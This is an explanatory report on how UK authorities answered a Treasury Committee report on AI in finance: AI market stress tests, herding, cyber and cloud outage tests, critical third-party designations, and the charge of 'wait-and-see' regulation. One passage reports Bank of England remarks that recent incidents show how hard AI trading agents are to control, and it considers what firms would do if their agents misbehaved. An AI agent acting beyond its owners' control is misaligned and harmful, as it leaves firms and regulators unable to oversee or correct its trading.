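A market test would need a scenario, but the initial shock could be unrelated to AI, such as an unexpected jump in inflation. The test would be AI-specific if the Bank examined how firms' AI responded to the shock and whether those responses made it worse. A scenario in which AI shares crash but people make all the trading decisions would also involve AI, but it wouldn't show whether firms' AI systems herd.

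The Bank would also need much better data on firms' models. The October 2026 survey gives only percentages. To judge whether firms might act alike, the Bank would have to know which of them use the same model or data, whether a person approves each trade, and how quickly each firm can switch its system off. The Bank has no regulatory power over some of the relevant firms, such as overseas hedge funds, so it would depend on their cooperation.

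Trading firms would be reluctant to hand over their models, and regulators might struggle to understand them. David Geale told the committee that the FCA's supervisors "are not coders". A more practical approach would be to send every firm the same invented market conditions and ask what its system recommends. Each firm would have to record the version it used, because a supplier might update the model between the two rounds. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the committee that knowing when a model has changed is one of the hardest parts of understanding it.

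An AI-specific stress test also needs assumptions about how AI would react. In the existing system-wide exercises, firms can ask their managers how they would respond to a crisis. If a manager normally follows a model, the firm has to run the model, possibly many times, because some models produce different outputs from the same input.

The Bank could still learn something without a precise prediction. In the bond example, the usual buyers will take £1.6bn, so the market can cope if up to 16 of the 40 firms each sell £100m. If the AI systems at 20 firms recommend selling, £400m of bonds has no buyer, and if those at 36 firms do, £2bn has none. The Bank may not know how many firms would sell, but it knows that trouble starts when more than 40% sell together, so it can look for evidence on whether that much agreement is plausible. UK banks already use this method, called reverse stress testing,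 to find out what would make their own business fail.

A system-wide test could also check whether a safety measure that works for one firm still works when many firms use it at once. If one firm switches off a malfunctioning trading system, others can take over its business. But if 30 firms switch theirs off in the same ten minutes, the market loses many buyers as well as sellers. Hall's kill switch could then make bonds harder to sell at any price.

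A pass mark would be difficult to set and probably unhelpful at first. A firm that quickly sells its £100m of bonds has protected its clients and would deserve to pass, even though the market fails if 25 firms do the same. But if firms cannot fail a test, nobody has to act on its findings. Such a test can still be useful, as the first system-wide exercise showed. The Bank then began to explore changes to the market in which investors borrow against gilts.

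### Can anyone model this yet?

The main argument against a market test is that nobody knows how AI would behave in a crisis. The FPC acknowledged in July 2026 that AI outputs are hard to anticipate reliably, and that the more autonomous systems are hard to check in fast-changing markets. Few firms let AI agents trade, so the Bank also has little behaviour to observe. If it had to invent the agents' reactions, it might produce precise loss figures with hardly any evidence behind them.

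Past data might not help much either. Hall reminded the committee that before 2008 banks had combined mortgages from different parts of the US, assuming they would not all go bad together, but that how closely their losses moved together was "subject to change". The same could be true of trading models that usually make different trades. Even if no more than a quarter of them sold on the same day over a whole year, nearly all of them could still do so later.

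This argument is convincing against a test with a pass mark, but much weaker against an exploratory test. In 2021 the Bank asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses from climate change in three 30-year scenarios. Nobody could check the estimates against experience, and the Bank did not use them to set capital requirements, but they showed where firms lacked data and which risks firms had not thought about. An exploratory AI test could do the same. It would be useful to learn, for example, that half the participants could not find out whether their supplier also sells its model to their competitors, whatever losses they estimated.

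Research can also narrow the range of assumptions. The Bank is working on Project Logos with the London centre of the Innovation Hub at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. The project aims to let central banks observe how agents based on language models manage investments in a simulated market. If the agents usually bought different investments but nearly all sold after a certain kind of news, the Bank would have a good candidate for a stress-test scenario. But the results may not apply to trading firms that build their own models, so simulations cannot replace data from firms.

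If the Bank of England waits for evidence of how AI agents trade in a crisis, it will get that evidence only after many firms have come to rely on them, when changing course would be expensive. In November the Bank said recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The incidents make forecasts of agents' behaviour less reliable, but they make it more useful to ask firms what they would do if their agents misbehaved.

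The market half of the committee's demand therefore remains largely unmet. The authorities have accepted that such tests could be useful, started research and included falling AI valuations in an exercise on another subject. No UK authority has yet tested how firms' AI would respond to a market shock, or publicly committed to doing so. The Bank could not reasonably have been expected to finish a test by December 2026, but it could already have started collecting the necessary data, which does not require predicting what AI agents will do.

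### Tests of cyber-attacks and outages

The Bank has moved faster on cyber risk, partly because the threat became much more concrete after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Andrew Bailey said AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber" since the spring.

In July the FPC described three ways the threat could develop. In the best case, firms and their suppliers find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, though constant patching causes some outages. In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well, but a failure at a shared supplier, or in telecoms or energy, disrupts many of them at once. In the worst case, criminals soon get much better models, the number of unrepaired flaws rises sharply, and an attack could interrupt payments and trading across the system. The FPC used these scenarios to think about the risk, not to test firms, and no firm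 had to work out how it would cope.

The FPC said future tests would probably need to give more weight to several firms failing at the same time and to having less time to respond. Suppose ten banks depend on the same software supplier, which can help two banks a day restore their systems. A bank that tests itself alone may correctly conclude that it would recover within a day. But if an attack hits all ten, the last two would wait until the fifth day, and no bank would discover this from its own test.

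The FPC also wondered whether firms should have stronger ways to recover. One is to wipe the affected computers and rebuild everything from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down, perhaps letting customers withdraw some cash and receive their wages. A stress test could help the authorities decide whether the extra safety justifies the cost.

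UK Finance reported after the July publication that the Bank was considering AI scenarios in CBEST and STAR-FS, and Business Quarter reports that the Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities. Testers will presumably use, or at least imitate, the latest AI models. The test would then show whether a bank's staff could stop an intruder working at machine speed. But CBEST examines one firm at a time, so even a much better version could not show what happens when ten banks need the same supplier.

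The industry practised for that kind of problem in October 2026, when the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. A simulation is more like a fire drill than a capital test. Participants receive news of an unfolding incident, decide what to do, and find gaps in their plans, such as people they forgot to contact. This one partly addressed Hillier's question about an AI outage, because many AI systems run on the big clouds and would stop working if those failed. But AI can also go wrong while it keeps running. If an update made a widely used model approve fraudulent payments, every system would appear to be working normally, so someone would first have to notice the error.

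Another exercise, planned for December, will examine how the three authorities would coordinate their response to several incidents involving frontier AI at once. For instance, they might have to agree within hours whether to tell banks to disconnect from a supplier. The exercise should be useful preparation, but the committee will not learn from it whether the banks are ready.

The 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test comes closest to what the committee wanted. Business Quarter says the test's frontier AI scenario, which the Bank confirmed in November, will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual institutions and the wider sector would respond and restore services. This is an AI-specific stress test in the ordinary sense, although it is part of a regular exercise and doesn't cover the market shocks that the recommendation mentions.

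The Bank has accepted the cyber half of the committee's demand but has not yet run the test. Whether the test satisfies the committee will depend largely on the scenario. AI models improve within months, so a scenario based on what a particular model can do might already look mild when firms submit their answers. The Bank could avoid this by starting with the damage, such as ten banks losing their payment systems on the same morning, and asking how long they would take to recover.

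## Why does UK finance depend on a few technology suppliers, and who oversees them?

The major AI and cloud providers supply much of the AI used in UK finance and the computers it runs on. In its third recommendation, the committee asked HM Treasury to designate them as critical third parties by the end of 2026, so that regulators could oversee them directly. Three months before the report came out, an outage at one of these providers stopped customers of several large institutions from accessing their services online.

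### The outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. On 20 October 2025 it had a fault at its data centres in northern Virginia. Financial Institutions News reports that it restricted access to Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the website of HMRC, the tax authority. The fault also affected the Home Office, the driver licensing agency and the Department for Work and Pensions, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025).

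Amazon traced the problem to software that maintains a directory of the addresses programs use to reach its services. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left the entry for an important database blank. The database still worked, but programs could not find it. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed, and so did the apps customers had built on them. Amazon restored the entry within about three hours but took most of the day to get everything running normally.

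A customer in Leeds could therefore be unable to log in to her bank because of a blank entry in an Amazon system in Virginia, even if the bank's own software was working. Microsoft's cloud had an outage the following week, and PublicTechnology reported that the UK organisations affected included Heathrow Airport and NatWest. A bank that had moved everything from Amazon to Microsoft after the first outage would have been exposed to the second as well.

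AI did not cause either outage, and neither came close to threatening the financial system. Most people who could not open a banking app in the morning could wait until the evening. A failure lasting several days would be much more serious, especially if it stopped firms from paying wages or trading during a market crash.

### Why firms share suppliers anyway

Sharing a supplier can make every bank more reliable but the system more fragile. Suppose twenty banks each run their own data centre, and each data centre fails on one day in 1,000. Together, the banks lose an average of about seven days of service a year, nearly always one bank at a time. If all twenty move to the same cloud, which fails on only one day in 5,000, their combined average loss drops to about one and a half days a year. But about once every 14 years, all twenty go down on the same day, which would almost never happen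 with separate data centres.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why banks do not fix the problem on their own. Each bank's board made a sensible decision, but none had a reason to consider the harm from failing at the same time as its competitors.

Firms have even less choice with AI. Training a frontier model costs far more than most banks could justify, so they build on other companies' models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a worldwide survey, found that 63% of financial firms used external foundation models in internal workflows.

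A firm can protect itself against a cloud outage by running the same service on several clouds at once, as the payments company Form3 does. This is expensive because the firm needs staff who know each cloud and has to keep its data identical on all of them. A firm that only processes payments has a stronger reason to pay for this than a lender whose customers can wait a few hours to see their balance.

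### What the concentration figures mean

The Bank of England and the FCA asked about outside suppliers in both of their recent AI surveys:

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported AI systems that third parties supply | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the most important AI systems that third parties supply | 35% | 53% |
| Share of reported cloud relationships held by the three largest suppliers | 73% | 79% |

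In 2022 third parties supplied only 17% of all reported systems, according to Wraight. The 53% figure, which also appears in 凤凰网's summary of the Financial Times report on the survey, is the most worrying in the table because it covers the systems whose failure would do the most damage. The increase from 35% is large, but it is less certain than the 53% figure itself because the respondents changed.

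The 79% figure comes from 凤凰网. The Cambridge survey gives it some support, finding that the top three cloud companies serve more than 80% of financial firms worldwide. The 79% is the top three's share of relationships between firms and suppliers, not of firms or computing work. If 100 firms each named two suppliers, the top three would have 158 of the 200 relationships. A bank that runs its payments on one cloud and a small experiment on another counts equally towards both suppliers. The 2026 figure covers computing power as well as cloud services, so the change of category may partly explain the rise from 73%.

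When Hillier questioned the government on 4 November 2025, she said that three providers supplied 73% of cloud services in the UK. She had misread the earlier figure from the 2024 survey of AI in finance, in which the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. Lucy Rigby, then the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, answered that "cloud is not the same as AI", according to the Treasury Committee's transcript. She was right in general, since the survey found noticeably less concentration among suppliers of AI models than among cloud providers. The Bank of England reported that the top three accounted for 44% of the model providers named and 33% of the data providers named.

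Of the firms asked about third-party AI, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and 24% claimed deep knowledge of the technology. These shares add up to 105%, so if the same firms answered both questions, at least one in twenty did both. Press accounts therefore need a small correction. 凤凰网 describes the 81% as relying mainly on assurances and contracts, and Wraight describes them as relying on assurances instead of deep knowledge.

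Wraight reports that 40% of firms rate their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and that 63% expect to within one to three years. In the survey, 40% cited worries about security and resilience as a major constraint on their use of third-party AI, and 34% cited a lack of transparency.

### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

Regulators used to have no direct authority over companies like Amazon. They could tell a bank to manage its suppliers, but if the bank couldn't get answers from a much larger company, the regulators usually couldn't either. The Treasury Committee's 2019 report on IT failures helped prompt a change, and the UK government's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) credits it with highlighting the danger. In 2021 the FPC concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could increase risks to financial stability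 unless regulators could oversee those companies directly.

Parliament provided the powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The legal test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. In applying it, the Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the supplier's services, how many firms use them, and what kind of firms they are. A little-known company that processes banks' payments might meet the test, whereas a famous supplier of software for booking staff holidays would not, even if every bank used it.

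James Fairburn, a Treasury official, explained the procedure to the committee. The FCA, the PRA or the Bank recommends a supplier. The Treasury and the regulators then discuss the case with the company, which can make formal representations. If the Treasury decides to go ahead, it tells the company in writing which of its services the regime will cover, and puts regulations before Parliament. Fairburn expected the process to take about six months from first contact with the company.

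He also told MPs that the Treasury could not start the process without a recommendation. Later in the session, Hillier said she had confirmed that nothing in the Act prevented it from doing so. "We should check," Fairburn replied. Hillier was right, because the Act gives the Treasury the power and only requires it to consult the regulators. Waiting for their advice is sensible, since they know which services banks could not do without, but the Treasury can choose whether to wait.

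### What the regulators can demand

The regulators' rules, published in November 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025 and apply to each supplier once the Treasury designates it. The supplier must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026). The first self-assessment is due within three months of designation. The supplier must also manage the risks from its own suppliers and from changes to its systems, and map everything its critical services depend on.

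Mapping these dependencies could have helped before the October outage. A bank that rents computers in London may not know that part of the service relies on a database in Virginia. Amazon knows or can find out, and a regulator with a map could ask what would happen to British banks if the systems in Virginia failed. Mapping could not have stopped the two processes from interfering with each other.

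If the regulators are not satisfied with what a supplier tells them, they can order a section 166 report, in which an independent expert examines the supplier. They already use these reports on banks (Claims Journal, 2024). They can also direct a supplier to do something or stop doing it. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly, put conditions on its services to financial firms, or ban it from providing them.

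The UK regulators cannot fine a supplier. The European Union's similar regime allows fines of up to 1% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it fails to comply, for up to six months. The UK's strongest penalty is a ban, which is hard to use because banning Amazon from serving banks would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. The regulators will therefore depend on publicity and on the suppliers' wish to keep their financial customers. That is probably enough to make a cloud company provide documents and carry out tests, but perhaps not enough to make it rebuild something at great expense.

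Banks remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says the regime "complements, but does not replace" the existing rules on outsourcing. Small firms may mistakenly treat designation as an endorsement. Rachel Blake, who succeeded Rigby as Economic Secretary, tried to prevent this by telling the committee in a letter that designation implied no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

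### The committee's complaint about the delay

By October 2025, the rules had been in force for nine months and the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Hillier wrote to Rigby on the day of the Amazon outage to ask why AWS was not on the list. Rigby confirmed in a reply dated 29 October that there had been no designations.

MPs questioned Rigby about designation on 4 November. Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, pointed out that AWS and Google Cloud had both told the committee in writing that they expected to be designated. "They are waiting to be placed on to this regime," he said, and he thought the leading candidates were obvious from published data. Rigby replied that the authorities already monitored operational incidents closely and that their usual response had worked during the outage, but she accepted that the regime existed because something more was necessary.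 Dame Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative, asked whether there would be any designations within a year, and Rigby said she suspected there would be.

Neither Rigby nor Fairburn would tell the committee whether the regulators had recommended any supplier. Hillier and Rigby exchanged two more letters that month. The committee set its deadline in January. Hillier wrote in City AM that the government had the powers to better protect people from outages but was "dragging its feet".

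In its formal reply in April, the Treasury did not commit to the deadline. Hillier compared the department unfavourably with the Bank of England and said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Less than three months later, the Treasury designated four companies.

The Treasury was probably not inactive in April. If the process took the six months that Fairburn had described, the Treasury was already talking to the four companies by about 10 January, before the committee reported. In that case, the report did not start the process, although the outage and the questions in the autumn may well have sped it up. Secrecy also explains some of the Treasury's reluctance to commit itself. Rigby had told MPs that the names of candidates were market-sensitive, and a promise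 to designate the major cloud companies by December would have come close to naming them.

Nothing public happened in the eighteen months after the rules took effect, and secrecy does not explain this, because everyone could guess which companies would be named first. If the Treasury had begun discussions with Amazon in January 2025 and finished them in six months, Amazon would have been under supervision before the October outage. Customers would still have had trouble logging in, but the regulators would have had a right to ask Amazon about the outage.

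### Nine designated suppliers

The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, cover Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November the Treasury named five more companies, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock, best known as an investment manager, also sells Aladdin, a system that other investors use to manage their portfolios. Bloomberg supplies market data and trading tools. Bottomline and Form3 provide payments technology, and Broadridge processes trades and paperwork for investment firms.

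The second group shows that the Treasury is looking beyond the obvious cloud companies. It is also relevant to the worry about herding, because if Aladdin miscalculated the risk of a bond, many investors could get the same wrong number at the same time. But the regime is about keeping services running, so it is unclear how far the regulators could question the calculations themselves.

The list omits CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025) puts the banking sector's losses from that incident at $1.15 billion. The EU designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, and a year later the UK has designated fewer than half as many. The Treasury wants to keep the number small, which lets regulators focus on the suppliers that matter most but also means that a company can cause banks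 a lot of trouble without qualifying.

The companies responded favourably in public. Google Cloud said the regime could increase trust "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement", and Form3 called it an important step. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said that "a coherent global approach will be key". Bloomberg is also on the EU's list, so it has good reason to want UK and EU regulators to avoid requiring the same test in two different formats. Companies rarely criticise a new supervisor in public, so these statements are poor evidence of what they think about the cost.

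In a paper published in November, the trade body techUK argued that "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", as Wraight reports. It wants firms to have more control and more choice of supplier, and Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) says the paper presents competition in AI and cloud computing as a source of growth. The big cloud companies are among techUK's members and would lose business if British banks decided to own their technology. The argument is still a good one, because a single British-owned cloud that served every bank could fail just as an American one can. But more choice helps only if firms can switch. If a bank can choose from three clouds but needs two years to move between them, it can't switch in time when its provider goes down.

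### Do the designations cover AI models?

The committee wrote to six suppliers in 2025. Three of them, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, now have designated companies in their groups, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not. None of the nine designated suppliers or the 19 on the EU's 2025 list is a stand-alone developer of AI models.

That does not put all AI outside the regime, because the cloud companies sell AI as well. Google offers its own Gemini models, Microsoft offers OpenAI's, and Amazon offers Anthropic's. Whether the regulators oversee these products depends on which services the Treasury listed in its letters to the companies. There seems to be no public list. The Treasury has said only that oversight applies to specific systemic services, "such as certain technology platforms", and not to a company's entire business. A bank's position therefore depends on how it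 gets its AI:

| How the bank gets the model | Example | Does the oversight reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| It builds a model and rents computers to run it | A fraud model on Amazon's cloud | Probably the computers, but not the model |
| It uses a developer's model through a cloud company | Claude through Amazon | Only if the Treasury listed that service |
| It buys from the developer | ChatGPT accounts from OpenAI | Not the model, but perhaps the cloud it runs on |

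Even where the Treasury has listed a model service, the regulators would deal with the cloud company. Amazon has to manage the risks from its own suppliers, so the regulators could ask it how its customers would cope if Anthropic suddenly withdrew a model. But Amazon cannot explain why Anthropic's latest update gives different answers from the last one.

Publishing the list of covered services would let a bank find out whether anyone oversees its AI supplier. Attackers might use the list to choose targets, but the added risk would be small because they can already guess that banks depend on Amazon's databases.

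### Should the Treasury designate AI developers?

The Treasury has met the cloud half of the committee's recommendation, more than five months early. Whether it has met the AI half depends partly on the wording. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), the committee wanted designation for AI and cloud providers "considered critical to the sector". The Treasury could reasonably say that no AI developer is critical yet and that it has therefore met the recommendation in full, though it does not appear to have made this argument.

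One reason to consider designating an AI developer is how widely financial firms use its models. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, while 46% used Amazon's cloud. By this measure, OpenAI reaches more of the industry than Amazon, which the Treasury has already designated.

The legal test also depends on how much harm a supplier's failure would cause. Customers may be unable to see their money if Amazon's cloud fails, whereas a day without ChatGPT would mostly leave staff at most firms without help writing emails. Firms in the October 2026 survey gave their highest rating for importance to about 7% of their AI systems, and third parties supplied 53% of those, so fewer than 4% of all reported systems were both very important and from outside. Some of those will be fraud detectors or credit models unrelated to OpenAI or Anthropic.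 The FPC judged in March that firms had not yet adopted generative AI in a way that presented systemic risk, which also suggests that the developers did not meet the test at the time.

Models are also easier to replace than cloud services, at least in principle. A bank's program can send the same question to a different developer's model within seconds. The bank would have to test the second model in advance, because it may answer differently. Switching also works less well if every firm has the same backup. If OpenAI went down and thousands of firms switched to Anthropic in the same hour, Anthropic might not have enough computers to serve them.

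The case for designation is getting stronger. The Bank of England said in November 2026 that advances in frontier AI were deepening the connections between financial firms through shared technologies and suppliers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, lists heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers among the risks of AI. Neither calls for designating a particular developer. In July, the committee welcomed the first four designations, said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use expanded, and asked for close monitoring.

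Blake described the designations as a rolling programme, and the law sets no limit on their number. The Treasury would not disclose talks with an AI developer, so it may already be holding them. But designation takes six months, which is slow for this industry. If banks started to run payments through one developer's agents in spring 2027, and the regulators took three months to notice and recommend designation, the developer would not be supervised until around the end of that year.

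The regulators could shorten the delay by working out now what would make a developer critical, such as a certain number of large banks being unable to make payments without its models. They could collect the figures from the banks, which they already supervise, without designating anyone. They could reasonably start with their own survey, if it asked firms which developer's model each important system uses and how long the firm could manage without it.

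## Were the authorities waiting and seeing?

The late start to the critical third parties regime is part of the evidence for the committee's broadest criticism, that the authorities were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The phrase means that the authorities were watching AI but putting off action until something went wrong. Nobody disputes that they were watching, so a long list of surveys and meetings does not refute the criticism. To refute it, the authorities have to show that they acted before harm appeared and that firms had to change what they did as a result.

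Waiting makes sense if harm builds up slowly, if victims can get their money back, and if the authorities can act quickly once they see a problem. A lender that wrongly refuses applicants can compensate them later, but a cyber-attack that stops payments may come without warning. New powers also take years to put in place. The FPC pointed to the risk from cloud companies in 2021, but the Treasury didn't designate the first of them until 2026.

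### The committee's grounds

The committee based part of its case on what the authorities had not done by January 2026. The FCA had published no practical guidance on AI, the Bank of England had run no AI-specific stress test, and the Treasury had designated no suppliers. The committee based the rest on what the authorities' own witnesses said. At the hearing on 15 October 2025, Hillier asked them whether they knew what they were looking for, "or are you waiting for something to go wrong before you act?"

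The committee's report quotes Tom Mutton of the Bank, who said that supervision had to deal with "the impact of situations when they occur". The quotation is weak evidence that the authorities were waiting and seeing, although it sounds like an admission on its own. The report has "instead" where the committee's transcript has "Also". Mutton had just said that supervisors could not rely entirely on preventing and detecting errors, and he went on to call for "the right balance between prevention, detection, and remediation". Any sensible regulator plans for failures as well as trying to prevent them.

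Other answers from the same hearing better support the committee's view. Jonathan Hall of the FPC said of the risks from AI, "We are watching them", and added that the FPC would respond if they grew. David Geale of the FCA knew of no case in which the regulator had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate. The FCA did question larger firms about their plans for AI before the firms went ahead. But several of the warning signs Geale listed, such as complaints and ombudsman cases, appear only after customers have had a problem. He also doubted that the FCA could spot a rogue piece of data in a firm's model.

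The lack of interventions could mean that firms had been careful, as both Geale and Mutton thought, but neither could be sure. Mutton said the Bank would never be able to say that every institution fully understood its AI.

### How the authorities defended themselves

The Treasury replied that it supported safe adoption of AI, "not adoption at any cost", in the words of Financial Institutions News. It disputed that the regulatory framework was ineffective, arguing that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of their technology. The FCA made a similar argument about its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, the law on harmful online content. The plan would help with some of the dangers of chatbots, but would not by itself entitle someone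 who followed bad investment advice to compensation.

The Bank gave the most detailed defence. In her letter of 1 April 2026, Breeden wrote that the Bank was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies" and described about four years of work on AI. She closed by arguing that the Bank had "invested heavily in analysing the current and future risks" rather than waiting and seeing. That analysis is useful, but nobody disputes that the Bank did it.

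Breeden also promised that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She named four areas that the FPC monitors: AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in markets, AI suppliers, and cyber-attacks. She did not say what level of risk in any of them would justify action by the FPC. The FPC could say, for example, that it would seek new powers once AI agents handled a tenth of trading in government bonds. Any such number would be rough, but without one it is hard for MPs to tell whether the FPC has good reason to wait or is failing to act.

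### What was in place before January 2026

The authorities' replies cited these earlier measures, among others:

| Measure | Date | What it required of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper by the Bank and the FCA | 2022 | Nothing; it asked for their views |
| Model risk principles | 2023 | Large banks had to manage their models better |
| The FCA's AI Update | April 2024 | Nothing new; it explained existing rules |
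| Rules for critical third parties | November 2024 | Nothing until the Treasury designated a supplier |
| The FPC's paper on AI | April 2025 | Nothing; it analysed risks |
| AI Consortium | May 2025 | Nothing; members join to give advice |
| The FCA's AI testing services | 2025 | Conditions only for firms that volunteered |
| Industry roundtables | Late 2025 | Nothing; the Bank asked about obstacles to AI |

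The model risk principles are the best evidence that the Bank was not waiting and seeing. Under them, the PRA expects banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by risk and have them checked by people who did not build them. The principles are not law, but a bank that ignored them would have to justify itself to the PRA. In October 2025 the PRA met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how the principles apply to machine learning. Topics included overfitting, where a model learns quirks of past data that won't recur. However, the principles don't cover insurers, which were already heavy users of AI in 2024.

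The discussion paper supports the committee's case more than the Bank's. It set out how existing rules applied to AI and asked whether they needed to change. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely but, as Breeden acknowledged, respondents also suggested that "live guidance or best practice could be helpful". The Bank and the FCA published this feedback in October 2023. The FCA did not publish its examples of good practice until October 2026, which is a long time to take over a suggestion the authorities had asked for.

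The AI Consortium, which brings together people from the public and private sectors, can only advise the Bank and the FCA. Its members are studying firms' dependence on a few model suppliers, AI's move into riskier uses such as trading, the difficulty of explaining generative AI, and the danger that AI could make trouble spread faster through markets. The committee has similar concerns. Breeden said the consortium would publish a report in 2026.

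The authorities could fairly object that the table leaves out the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which bound firms' use of AI throughout. General rules have worked against bad software before. Geale told MPs that the FCA had taken enforcement action over a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm. But both sets of rules would have existed even if the regulators had never thought about AI, so they are poor evidence that the regulators were acting on it.

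### What came later, and why

The authorities have done much more since January 2026, but the committee's report did not cause all of it. The PRA's letter making AI a supervisory priority for 2026 dates from the same month as the report, so staff had probably drafted it before the report came out. The October survey was the fourth in a regular series. The FCA launched the Mills Review only a week after the report and, as HFW points out, noted the committee's interest in its approach when announcing it. But a regulator can hardly set up a review in a week, so the inquiry, which by then had run for almost a year, is a likelier influence than the report.

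Anthropic's Mythos model was another cause of the work on cyber-attacks. In his letter to Hillier of 9 July, Andrew Bailey wrote that the Bank of England had concentrated on frontier AI and cyber risk "since the release" of the model. But shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, Breeden had told the committee that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests. Mythos therefore explains the urgency of the work better than it explains the original plan. The committee may deserve some credit for the plan, although Breeden described it as work already under way.

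Bailey gave the committee some credit on critical third parties. He wrote that the new cyber threat reinforced the importance of putting the regime into practice, "as the Committee emphasised in its recent AI inquiry". The acknowledgement was real, but it was also a courtesy to the MP who would question him five days later. The regulators had been pressing for progress too. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in July that the regulators had recommended moving ahead "some time ago".

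The report probably had most influence on the FCA's examples of good practice. The FCA promised them in the month its reply came out and met the committee's deadline. But firms had already been asking for something similar for years.

The authorities have done least to meet the committee's demand for a test of AI-driven market shocks, which also has the least outside support. An Amazon outage strengthened the case for designations, Mythos did the same for cyber tests, and firms wanted clearer guidance. No comparable event has made a market test urgent. This suggests that the report was most effective when it added to pressure from elsewhere, although a market test is also the hardest of the committee's requests to carry out.

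### Should rules name the technology?

Hall argued that the authorities' "technology-agnostic" approach is most valuable while the technology is changing quickly, because firms adopting something new already know what regulators expect of them. He added that "technology agnostic is not technology blind" and that the Bank could change its approach if AI created a problem that needed specific rules.

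Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's deputy chief executive, described a case to the Treasury Committee in July 2026 that shows the approach working. A firm noticed that its system was automatically refusing credit to customers with additional mobility needs much more often than expected. The cause was a rule that turned down people whose main income was benefits, and the firm corrected it. The firm found the problem by looking at results for vulnerable customers, as the Consumer Duty encourages. This check did not depend on whether the system counted as AI, so it could catch a problem that a law covering only AI might have missed.

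Firms tend to like this approach. The Bank held three roundtables in late 2025: one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with insurers, and one with global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. Breeden said these showed industry support for the PRA's framework, but also a need for risk management to develop as firms adopt more complex AI. UK Finance (2025) had told the committee that it favoured guidance and a focus on outcomes, led by the existing authorities. PFS, the professional body for financial planners, welcomed the committee's report but thought good governance could deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation.

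These views are good evidence that the rules do not stop firms from using AI, but much weaker evidence that the rules protect customers. Everyone at the Bank's roundtables came from a regulated firm, and the Bank wanted to learn what was holding back firms' use of AI. Consumer groups might have given different answers. Firms also want more detail. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, which is meant to speed up adoption, says they "continue to request more practical articulation" of how general principles, including the Consumer Duty and the rules on accountability, apply to AI. The committee's complaint was very similar.

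General rules have a more serious weakness with risks that no single firm creates, such as herding or dependence on the same supplier, because the system can fail even when every firm follows the rules on its own conduct. The critical third parties regime fills part of the gap for suppliers and can cover them whether or not they sell AI, but there is nothing similar yet for herding.

### How the EU treats credit and insurance

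In 2024, the European Union passed a law specifically on AI, the AI Act. It classes AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except when its purpose is to detect fraud. AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance is also high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender or insurer that uses the system has to assess beforehand how it could affect people's rights and assign competent staff to oversee it.

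The EU's approach would most affect developers, over whom the FCA has hardly any power. In the earlier example of the wrongly refused loan, the AI Act would give the company behind the faulty update its own legal duties.

But the Act would not help with much of what worried the committee. Car insurance, the source of most of the British evidence on postcodes and ethnicity, is not on the high-risk list. The high-risk rules on credit and insurance do not address herding either.

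The timetable is another problem. The requirements for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so by early December 2026 they would have applied for only four months, too short a time to show whether they prevent unfair refusals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that would help firms comply were not ready.

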